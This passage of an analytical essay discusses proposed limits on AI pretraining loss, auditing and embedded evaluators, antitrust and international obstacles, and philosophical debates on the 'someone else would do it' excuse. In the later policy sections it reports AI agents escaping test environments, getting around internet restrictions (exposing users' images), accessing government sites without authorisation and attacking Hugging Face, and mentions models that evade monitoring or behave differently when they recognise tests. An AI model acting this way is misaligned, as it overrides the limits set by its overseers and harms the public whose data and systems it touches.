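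An auditor would notice that, but might not notice if a company trained a model to give one token in 50 a tenth of the probability it otherwise would. This would raise the loss by ln 10 ÷ 50, or about 0.046, which is more than the 0.03 difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's stronger unreleased model. The company could later undo the change with more training.

Larsen and his co-authors, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, would have auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain models to bring out hidden abilities. Davidmanheim agrees that a company could deliberately worsen its model's loss (a measure of prediction error), but thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate.

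Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that behaves in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of practice tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further training would be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build something smarter despite the limit.

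Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder to measure. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

### Setting the limit, and lifting it

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit not to cross a first limit until they reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. He did not propose an exact number for the limit. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68–0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

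The companies would have to agree quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At that rate, the loss would fall from 0.73 to 0.70 in a little over two months and to 0.68 in under four. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, the same drops would have taken about 1.4 and 2.3 years.

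Deciding when to lift a limit may be even harder. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. Pachocki also did not say who would judge whether developers had reached the milestone.

Research would also continue while the limit was in force. Suppose companies spend a year finding better methods without using them in larger models, then catch up with the old trend within three months of the limit's end. They would make 15 months' progress in three months, five times the normal speed, just when the models were most dangerous. Larsen and colleagues call such unused progress an "overhang". They still think a loss limit would do more good than harm, because the year's delay is worth something and companies might lift the limit gradually. They would prefer to restrict research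 on better pretraining algorithms as well.

Stein-Perlman would rather cap compute or make companies wait before they deploy a finished model. Either policy would leave an overhang, because a company under a compute cap could put its spare chips back into capabilities research when the cap ended, and a company made to wait would already have the stronger model.

### Checking on rivals

新智元 reports that OpenAI complained in November that it often has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow the same standards. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to improve their safeguards, and it says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A company in that position would be more willing to pause again if it could see that its rivals were pausing too.

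Outsiders can test a finished model, but they can't see how a company trained it or what else it has in development. OpenAI measured its published losses on code from its private codebase, so outsiders can't check them. Embedded evaluators could check them. They might run each company's models on a test text that only the evaluators hold, read the training code and see which large training runs are under way. Amodei also wants them to report incidents and judge whether the company is keeping its safety promises.

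He compares them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers, and even those are not always enough. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, found that supervisors had noticed many of its weaknesses but had not forced it to fix them quickly enough. An evaluator such as METR, which a company invites in, can report a problem but cannot order anyone to stop.

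METR's November report on Anthropic was an early trial of this kind of access, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, has no inside information but strongly suspects that the unredacted report includes Anthropic's loss figures. If he is right, Anthropic withheld information in November that it then published in December, after OpenAI had gone first.

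A pacing agreement could work even if some information is redacted. An evaluator could tell rivals only whether a company was above or below the agreed limit. Rivals would then have to trust the evaluator instead of the company, which is easier if the same evaluator works inside every company. So far only Anthropic has made this commitment.

### Would it be legal?

Rival companies that agree to limit what they make may violate American competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that lose a private suit can owe three times the damage they caused. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

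Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. A society of American engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and the engineers could not overrule that decision.

Regulators have also punished agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the US government accused carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a similar agreement about cleaning diesel exhaust. AI companies could argue that they would be delaying a dangerous technology rather than one that reduces harm, but they would still be agreeing to sell customers a worse product than they could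 make.

Other kinds of cooperation carry less legal risk. Companies can generally share safety research, help write technical standards and lobby for a law together. Each can also adopt a limit on its own. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as something labs could "individually" use. Whether or not he had competition law in mind, separate decisions are legally safer than a joint one. But a company that really decides alone can't be sure that its rivals will do the same.

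The government could permit rival companies to slow down together in several ways. The Justice Department can announce in advance that it does not plan to challenge an agreement, but private parties could still sue. Congress could exempt the agreement from antitrust law. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can also sponsor voluntary agreements that give their members a defence against antitrust suits, as it did for medical supplies in 2020.

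A law that set the limit itself would be simplest, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Anthropic's draft bill, which it circulated confidentially in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October, would not have set such a limit. The Next Web reported that month that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

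The bill falls short of what Amodei's essay requires, because a power to block models one at a time in an emergency does not slow the whole industry. His call on 30 November for a law to slow frontier AI comes closer.

### Countries that stay out

Suppose American companies are four months ahead of Chinese ones, roughly the gap that Epoch AI found between the best closed and the best open-weight models. If the Americans slow to half speed and the Chinese do not slow down, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after eight months. In that time the Americans make four months' progress instead of eight, so they gain four months, the same as their original lead. Slowing down more would use up the lead sooner, and slowing down less would use it up later, but they would still gain four months.

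Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By his estimate, then, American companies need a lead of a year or two to slow down that long without falling behind China. Anthropic hopes to gain about that much from tighter chip controls and a stop to distillation. Slowing AI and holding China back are therefore parts of one plan for Amodei, though the second part gives Chinese leaders little reason to cooperate.

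Slowing down would gain more time if Chinese companies make progress partly by copying. If half their progress depends on American models, they would slow to three-quarters speed when the American companies slowed to half. The American lead would then last 16 months, and the slowdown would provide eight extra months. The prospects are worse if the American companies keep discovering better algorithms that they don't use. Stein-Perlman warns that China could steal these, which would probably end the slowdown suddenly.

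If China joined an agreement, US companies could slow down without giving up their lead over Chinese ones. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on a narrow limit, affirming that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither country wanted to hand that decision to AI anyway, whereas both want more capable AI.

As the UN General Assembly opened in September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, called for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026. As of December 2026, no treaty limits how capable AI may become.

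### Has anything slowed?

Cotra and colleagues' figures suggest the opposite. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, though the exact ratio is uncertain. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the speed-up may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured the losses. OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts that the measurement explains the speed-up.

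Companies kept developing new models after the calls for restraint. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic's loss curve includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model at the time.

The companies have paused some work. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI halted some frontier training in August after a model escaped its test environment. 凤凰网科技 reported that the September pause followed further incidents. In one, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and used public chatbot services, which exposed users' images. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites.

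Anthropic's pause is different because no accident prompted it. On 30 November the company said it would delay the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. At OpenAI's recent pace, six weeks of progress lowers loss by about 0.018, a reduction that used to take nearly ten months. A short delay therefore holds back more capability now than it would have a few years ago. But Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the model may be ready less than six weeks late, or be more capable when it is.

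It is too early to call the effort a failure. Companies had probably begun work on many of the autumn's models before Amodei published his essay, and nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without it. He also predicted that paced progress would still seem fast, so rapid progress could mean either that the plan worked or that nobody slowed down. If companies agreed on a numerical limit, it would be clear whether each one had kept to it.

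A more cynical explanation is that companies gain from talking about restraint while they compete. The accord that six of them signed at the White House on 29 September calls for internal controls, internal checks on those controls, outside audits and board oversight. The same day, OpenAI presented a range of more autonomous products, and reporters were going through a leaked Anthropic prospectus that included both a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A limit set near the leaders' current level could also protect them from smaller rivals.

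But some of what they did required sacrifice. OpenAI gave up a commercial secret when it published its losses, and ten days after selling shares to the public, Anthropic delayed a model. A company that only wanted good publicity could have got it with a smaller sacrifice. These actions are evidence that the leaders mean what they say, but not that they would keep slowing down if a rival refused to.

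### Which promises bind anyone

President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). However, its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Altman has suggested that the companies could use their regular meetings to discuss limits based on loss.

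| Commitment or rule | Whom it covers | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| The employees' statement | Its 1,171 signatories | Nothing. It is a request to the US government. |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Anthropic's reputation. |
| The White House accord | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | The signatories' reputations and pressure from the president. |
| Common limits on loss | Nobody yet | Nothing. There is no agreed number or judge. |
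| Anthropic's six-week delay | Anthropic | Nothing outside the company. |
| California's transparency law | Large developers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not limit capabilities. |

California's law could do slightly more than it does now if developers wrote loss limits into their published safety frameworks, because those voluntary promises would then carry a legal penalty. But the $1 million penalty is very small compared with the $38 billion cost of a large data center, and a company that wanted to cross its limit could first rewrite the framework, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

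## Whether "someone else would do it" lessens responsibility

Since no agreement binds every developer, each can defend its work by saying that if it stopped, its rivals would carry on. Philosophers have argued about this defence, the replacement excuse, since the 1970s, mostly using examples from weapons research and the arms trade.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known example comes from Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on whether or not George joins it, and that the post would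 otherwise go to a chemist without his scruples, who would probably push the research faster. He admits that this other man's zeal is one reason he wants George to have the job.

Utilitarians judge acts by how much good or harm they do, so they would tell George to accept. Williams disagreed, arguing that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. George has made opposition to these weapons part of his life. If he must give that up as soon as someone else's plans change which choice does the most good, his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity.

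Whether a choice changes the outcome, whether it is wrong, and whether the person who made it deserves blame are separate questions. A doctor may kill a patient with a drug she had good reason to think would save him. She changed the outcome for the worse, but nobody should blame her. If two gunmen shoot someone at the same moment and either shot would have been fatal, each gunman may have changed nothing and still deserve blame. So even if an AI company could prove that powerful AI would arrive on the same day without it, it would answer only the question about the outcome.

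### Does it really make no difference?

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) discusses a scientist in much the same position as Williams's George. Glover noted that people could defend taking almost any terrible job by saying that someone else would do it, because somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer. But he found this excuse surprisingly hard for anyone who judges acts by their consequences to refute.

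Glover thought people often say that an act makes no difference when it makes a small one. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover answers that if 100 such acts add up to a harm, each counts as a hundredth of it.

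This reasoning does not work for an election, where a candidate who would lose by 1,000 votes still loses if one more vote cuts the margin to 999. Whether anyone ever builds powerful AI is like an election, because one company's withdrawal would probably not change the result. The timing of its arrival and how carefully its developers test it are more like the beans, because a company that brings powerful AI forward by three weeks makes a small difference to billions of people.

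Small changes in the chance of a disaster count too. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argued that probabilistic risk assessment accounts for supposedly imperceptible effects on large numbers of people better than the philosopher Derek Parfit's approach, which judges such acts as part of a set. If a company raises the chance of a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people by one hundredth of a percentage point, it adds 800,000 expected deaths. A company that lowers the chance by the same amount prevents as many expected deaths, so this way of counting can also favour taking part.

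Glover's scientist also has to consider less direct effects of his choice. If he declines the job, he might find more useful work, which the other applicant probably would not have looked for. Refusing on principle might also make weapons research slightly less respectable among his colleagues, which the other applicant would not do by being turned down. If he takes the job but secretly plans to work as slowly as he can without getting fired, he will have to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

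Such effects can build on themselves. Glover calls this a spiral and compares it to a run on a currency, in which each person who sells makes others more likely to sell. A single refusal can therefore matter more than it seems. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI, left the company and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares by refusing. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI released most former employees from them. OpenAI could easily replace Kokotajlo as a researcher, but another researcher in his place might well have signed.

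Williams doubted that George's choice would influence anyone, because George is not a public figure. The heads of AI companies are public figures, and others in the industry watch what they do.

### Blame when the outcome was fixed

Suppose none of these effects matter and the outcome was fixed. Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that people can still be responsible for what they do. At the time, nearly all philosophers accepted that a person is responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise. Frankfurt imagined a man called Black, who wants Jones to do something and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to refuse, Black will force him to do it, perhaps by hypnosis or by tampering with his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems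 just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

Frankfurt concluded that having no alternative excuses people only if it is the only reason they acted as they did. By that standard, if a company's leaders would build powerful AI for the money, the prestige or the scientific interest even if every rival stopped, then their rivals' plans are not why they are building it and do not excuse them. A company can make its motives easier to check by promising to stop if its rivals stop. Anthropic has made a weaker promise, to delay if all its leading competitors can show that their own systems are safe.

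Philosophers still dispute Frankfurt's example. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a "flicker of freedom" response, which holds that Jones keeps a small alternative because he could have given the sign that would have made Black step in. Kadri Vihvelin (2000), in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, thinks that Frankfurt's argument should not persuade anyone who starts from the common-sense view. But AI developers are no less responsible if these critics are right. No one like Black would force Altman to keep working if he decided to retire. George and Altman can both refuse, even if they can't prevent the result, so they are responsible for their choices on both the common-sense view and Frankfurt's.

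### What people do together

Derek Parfit asked how an act could be wrong if it had no noticeable effect. In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, each of 1,000 torturers presses a button that increases the pain of 1,000 victims by an amount too small for any of them to feel. Together they cause agony. Parfit's solution was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. On this view, several AI companies could each act wrongly by taking part in a dangerous race, even if the race would have gone on without any one of them. The philosopher Jeff McMahan told the New Statesman that Parfit's solution is "not uncontentious".

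Parfit (1988) later changed his mind. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do*, he wrote that the mistake had been his own, and that we never need to appeal to what people do together. He returned to an example in which two men shoot him at the same moment and either shot would have killed him. Neither man made him worse off, so judged by outcomes, they acted wrongly together but not individually. But if each man meant to kill him without knowing about the other, each acted wrongly in the ordinary sense. Parfit thought that blame depends on what people intend and try to do, so it would be fair to punish each man as severely as a successful murderer.

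The case is harder if each man fires only because he knows that the other is about to. Parfit held that if they agreed on this beforehand, each acted wrongly in making the agreement, since it made the other more likely to shoot. AI companies have not agreed to race, but a company that announces it will carry on whatever happens may similarly make its rivals more likely to race. If so, it can't treat their decisions as independent of its own.

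If there was no agreement, the answer depends on what happens when one person holds back alone. If this does no harm, Parfit thought that people who care about consequences should hold back if there is even the slightest chance that enough others will too. If it makes things worse, for example by letting a reckless rival win, it is right to hold back only if others are likely enough to do the same. This is like the game in which a developer should show restraint only if its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so, except that the payoffs are for the world instead of the company.

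Others think an act can matter morally because of its causal role, even if it adds nothing to the total harm. Petersson argues in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that Parfit's original examples seemed convincing because, in each one, everyone in the group has some causal connection to the harm.

### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) applies this to companies too and rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing, because it would excuse everyone involved. If six companies build something disastrous and each says that the other five would have built it anyway, accepting the excuse from one means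 accepting it from all six.

Braham and van Hees call such a result a "responsibility void". Their earlier *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) argued that theorists had been too quick to conclude that such gaps exist. Thompson avoids this void by changing the test for causing something. He asks whether an act would have been necessary for the harm if nobody else had been ready to cause it. By that test, each of the six companies is a cause.

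Thompson also recommends describing the harm precisely. After the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, investigators might have struggled to name one person who caused all the environmental damage, but they could ask who had failed to take the usual safety precautions. With AI too, the replacement excuse can cover only what a rival would have done in the same way. Another company might have trained a model as capable as the ones OpenAI was testing in July 2026, but it doesn't follow that it would have let hundreds of agents escape their test and attack Hugging Face, or taken nine days to connect its own agents to the attack.

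In his 2000 book *Complicity*, the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that people who intentionally take part in a group's project are accountable for what the group does, regardless of how much difference each person makes. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Hundreds of aircraft took part, and the city would still have burned with one crew fewer, but Kutz held every crew accountable for the destruction.

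This fits the employees of a single AI company well. An engineer who helps to train a dangerous model shares responsibility for it even if a colleague could have written the same code. It fits rival companies less well, because they don't share a project and each would be glad if the others failed. Kutz found unorganised harms, such as pollution by many unconnected people, harder to deal with. Companies can still share some responsibility for what their rivals do. Blomberg quotes the philosopher John Gardner, who wrote that "my actions include my actions of contributing to your actions". If a company's launch leads a rival to cut its safety testing, the rival is responsible for that decision and the company is responsible for contributing to it.

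### The case for taking the job

In another of Williams's examples, the case for taking part is much stronger. Jim, a botanist, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives. Their captain offers to free 19 of them if Jim shoots the other one himself. If he refuses, the soldiers will kill all 20. The captives beg him to accept. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, but he found this less obvious than utilitarians do.

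If Jim refuses in order to avoid killing anyone himself, 19 people die whom he could have saved. Williams considered the charge that refusing would be "self-indulgent squeamishness" and admitted that it was powerful. He replied that Jim's horror is more than an unpleasant feeling to weigh against 19 lives, because it expresses Jim's belief that killing is wrong.

Glover was not satisfied with this. People can have strong moral feelings that they reject on reflection, as an atheist may feel guilty for staying in bed on a Sunday morning. He retold a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. Her guardian angel tries to pull her out with an onion, because she once gave an onion to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away and shouts that it is her onion, and the onion breaks. Glover thought that people make a similar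 mistake when they protect their own virtue in ways that leave others worse off. He argued that we can admire their character and still think they made the wrong choice.

The founder of a careful AI company can argue that the stakes are more like Jim's than George's. If powerful AI could kill billions of people and the founder could make that even slightly less likely, keeping a clear conscience would be a terrible reason to stay out. A more careful person's refusal to compete would not help the victims of a careless company's AI.

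But Jim knows exactly what will happen if he refuses. The captive he shoots would have died anyway, so he leaves nobody worse off, and the captives want him to do it. A founder, by contrast, has to guess what rivals will do and may expose people to a danger they would otherwise have escaped. The public has not asked anyone to build powerful AI, and in the few polls on superhuman AI, most Americans opposed it.

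### When "better us than them" works

For the argument to justify taking part, at least three things have to be true:

1. Somebody else would almost certainly do the work, and would do it worse.
2. The person who takes part really behaves better, and goes on doing so under pressure.
3. Taking part does not make the whole activity larger or faster.

The conditions interact. Suppose George's rival would do 100 units of harm in the job and George would do 80. Let *p* be the probability that the rival gets the job if George refuses, and *e* the extra harm George causes by enlarging the activity. Refusing leads to an expected 100*p* units of harm, and accepting leads to 80 + *e*. If *p* is 95% and *e* is zero, George does less harm by accepting, 80 units against 95. But if the rival then finds a job at another weapons laboratory and does 20 units of harm there, accepting leads to 100 units in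 total, and George should refuse.

Even if accepting the work would have better consequences overall, George may have other reasons to refuse. Williams would say that George's integrity still matters, and some people think that certain work is wrong whatever the consequences. Glover disagreed, holding that if the side effects really are too small to matter, we should accept the "someone else would do it" argument and do the work.

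It also matters who has to prove that the conditions hold. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct*, Klotz (2026) uses the precautionary principle to argue that people who want to build artificial general intelligence should have to show that its risks are manageable. A founder who uses the replacement excuse can reverse this burden by asking critics to prove that a rival would be no worse. Since founders benefit from believing that their rivals are reckless, it seems fairer to ask them for the evidence.

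### Joining a company and founding one

George's situation is closest to that of someone who applies for an existing job at an AI company. In a 2014 paper on replaceability and careers, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that people can do a lot of good by taking a well-paid but morally controversial job and giving much of the money away, partly because someone else would have done the job anyway. But he and Benjamin Todd later advised readers of 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit, against seriously harmful jobs in the vast majority of cases, even if the benefits seem to outweigh the harm. In its advice on leading AI companies, 80,000 Hours has been more cautious about jobs that mainly make models more capable than about safety jobs.

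Companies receive many applications for ordinary engineering jobs, so someone equally good probably would fill the post if one applicant turned it down. But a careful engineer who takes the job also has few chances to behave better than the next applicant, because the work mostly involves following the company's plan. The best researchers are harder to replace. In 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, which Meta would hardly do if it thought the next applicant was just as good. A researcher with an offer like that can't honestly say that refusing it would change nothing.

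Unlike George, who would fill a vacancy in an existing laboratory, founders open a new one. Google did not close its AI laboratories when Altman and Musk founded OpenAI to compete with it. Founding a company therefore tends to break the condition about enlarging the activity, and the benefits must be large enough to compensate. The founder must expect to win the race, or at least to make rivals more careful.

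The defense then depends on how much better the new company behaves. Anthropic's founders can at least point to its narrow lead in the Future of Life Institute's safety grades. Musk would struggle to argue that xAI, which got a failing grade, has put AI in safer hands.

Good intentions can also fade. The Obsolete Newsletter reports that Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but did not mention extinction in a 2024 essay about the future of AI. It suggests that as AI companies grew, pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators changed what their founders said in public, though it acknowledges that the founders may have changed their minds. Success doesn't always make founders less worried. Amodei also sounded more optimistic in 2024, but by 2026 he was calling for the industry to slow down.

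Deciding whether to close an AI company is different from deciding whether to found one. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, much of its money and many of its researchers might go to less careful rivals, so it could be right to keep the company open even if it was wrong to found it. But Williams warned that examples like his leave out how the person got into the situation. AI companies helped to start the race, whereas Jim came across the captives by accident. The companies remain responsible for their part in starting it, even if continuing is now the best option.

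### An excuse, a justification and a duty

People who say "someone else would do it" may mean that the act was not wrong, which is a justification, or that it was wrong but they are not to blame for it, which is an excuse.

The claim is a weak excuse. Thompson says that people usually escape blame because they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can't plead ignorance, since executives at all three companies have publicly said that AI could cause human extinction. Competition doesn't force them to build it either. Thompson compares officials who say they had no choice to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose his ship. The storm limits the captain's options, but he still chooses between them. Williams imagined the captain of the firing squad telling Jim "you leave me with no alternative", and commented that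 the man "would have been lying, like most who use that phrase". A company under competitive pressure may deserve less blame than one that would race without it, but it still deserves some if what it does is wrong.

The claim can succeed as a justification, but only if the three conditions hold closely enough for the good to outweigh the harm. A company that relies on it is saying that its work would be wrong, or at least much harder to defend, if its rivals were willing to stop. It therefore has a strong reason to find out whether they are willing and to help make it possible for all the companies to stop together.

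Thompson's idea of "design responsibility" supports such a duty. He argues that when many people contribute to a disaster, we should also ask who knew the system was defective and had the power to change it. People who could have changed the system but didn't may be responsible for the resulting harm, even if they could not have prevented that harm by acting differently within the system. AI company leaders understand the race better than almost anyone, and they can influence its rules by lobbying and by making promises to each other.

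A company can meet this duty without stopping alone, but it must say what would make it stop, let outsiders check what it is doing, and support rules that would bind it as well as its rivals, even if they cost it money. OpenAI took a small step of this kind when it published its loss figures, as did Anthropic when it decided to admit outside evaluators. Greg Brockman took a step in the opposite direction by supporting a political fund that backs opponents of strict AI regulation. He may sincerely believe that such regulation would do more harm than good. But if he also argues that OpenAI must build powerful AI because nobody can make its rivals stop, his support for the fund helps keep anyone from gaining the power to stop them.

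## How inevitability language affects who gets blamed

Critics of AI companies argue that calling powerful AI inevitable makes the companies seem less responsible for building it. "Someone else would do it" is a weak moral excuse, but people often accept weak excuses, so the critics could be right. For the language to have this effect, it would have to convince people that nobody is really choosing to build AI or that refusing would achieve nothing, and those people would then have to blame developers less.

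### Progress without anyone deciding

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, examined two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett argues that both men present AI as the next stage of history and hide the decisions of the companies and investors who are paying for it.

Altman puts the "Intelligence Age" at the end of a series that starts with the Stone Age. He writes that "we" have learned to turn melted sand into computer chips that can run AI, where "we" means all of humanity over thousands of years. He thinks this may be "the most consequential fact about all of history so far", and he sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked". Barkett calls that phrase passive. It is grammatically active, but it leaves out the people involved, as passive sentences often do. "We spent billions of dollars on deep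 learning, and it worked" would also show that somebody chose to pay for it.

Barkett's evidence about Amodei is weaker. The main example is Amodei's statement that AI could bring people more quickly to democracy and the rule of law, "where humanity was already headed". This is a claim about political values, and Amodei qualifies it with "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". His later remark that nobody can stop the bus would have been a much better example. Altman isn't a consistent fatalist either. He writes that the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with "compute, energy, and human will", and warns that AI will mostly serve the rich if people don't build enough infrastructure.

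Barkett is more convincing about what the essays leave out. Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and Amodei mentions Anthropic only twice. Yet both writers describe a wonderful future that depends on the kind of work their companies do, which Barkett calls "implicit indispensability". This resembles the combination of the inevitability and steering claims. That combination flatters a company because it lets the company attribute AI's dangers to the course of history and still take some of the credit if AI turns out well.

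A simpler explanation is that chief executives write this way to attract investors and avoid regulation. Barkett accepts that this partly explains the language but thinks it can't be the whole explanation, because rivals also have reasons to sound different from each other. Two essays are too few to settle the question, especially without similar essays from another industry for comparison. Barkett also acknowledges that a close reading can't show whether the essays persuade anyone.

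Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) adds in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises about a distant future are very hard to check, so they can keep attracting money and attention for years. Promises are easier to check when leaders give dates, as Amodei and Hassabis have.

### Inevitable unless someone acts

People outside AI companies also use the language of inevitability. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts with sharply different views of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity. Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* predicts abundance if governments leave technology and markets alone. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) studies the harm that AI already does to marginalised people, and expects AI to entrench inequality. Oldenburg and Papyshev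 conclude that all three are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its preferred solution.

That "unless" means people can still be blamed for the outcome. A doctor who says that a patient will die without surgery is not a fatalist, and if the surgeon then refuses to operate, the warning makes the refusal look worse. Similarly, MIRI wants governments to build an international "off switch" for AI development, and complains that AI companies are not approaching the problem "in an effective and serious way". DAIR defends the right to refuse to build harmful technology. Both use strong language about where AI is heading to hold people responsible for it. Even Andreessen blames the regulators and critics he thinks are holding progress back.

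The critics' claim is therefore too broad if it covers all talk of inevitability. Claims that AI will arrive whatever anyone does are the most likely to reduce blame. Amodei's statement that stopping AI is "fundamentally untenable" comes close to this, but his proposals for chip controls and, later, for a slowdown do not.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the power of large technology companies, argues that talk of AGI gives AI a "veneer of inevitability", since people assume that if one company doesn't build it, another will. The institute says this lets governments "sit on their hands" while existing AI affects their citizens. But it also describes the American government under both Biden and Trump as the industry's "chief enabler", using public investment and executive power to help American companies win. An official who thinks that somebody will build AGI may decide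 that regulation is pointless and use that as an excuse for doing nothing, or may decide that the government should help the country get there first.

It is also unclear how much the language matters to officials, who have other reasons to support AI companies, including economic growth, lobbying and fear of China. Oldenburg and Papyshev see deterministic assumptions in the AI policies of the European Union and five countries, but say they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers.

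### Does wording change blame?

In 2010 the psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky published three studies of how the grammar of a report affects blame. In one, all the participants watched the same video of the 2004 Super Bowl halftime show, in which Justin Timberlake pulled off part of Janet Jackson's costume and exposed her breast. Some participants read that he "ripped the costume" and others that "the costume ripped". The first group blamed him more and wanted him to pay 53% more in fines.

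"Deep learning worked" has the same grammar as "the costume ripped", so sentences like Altman's could plausibly reduce blame too. But the experiment's participants judged one man's part in an accident that lasted a second. People who read about AI see the names of OpenAI and its chief executive all the time, so one essay that leaves them out may not make much difference.

### Judging people who could have been replaced

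Critics also claim that people blame developers less if they think rivals would have done the same thing. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) tested a similar idea in *If not me, then who?*, using a story about a village that builds ships. Each ship needs one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. Participants saw who had helped build a ship and how many others in the village could have done each job, then rated each helper's responsibility from 0 to 100.

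Wu and Gerstenberg predicted these ratings from the chance that at least one possible replacement would have been available to step in. If each replacement *i* would have been available with probability *p*ᵢ, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). A carpenter with three possible replacements, each available half the time, is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, replaceable. A carpenter with only one such replacement is already 50% replaceable, so the first replacement makes the most difference.

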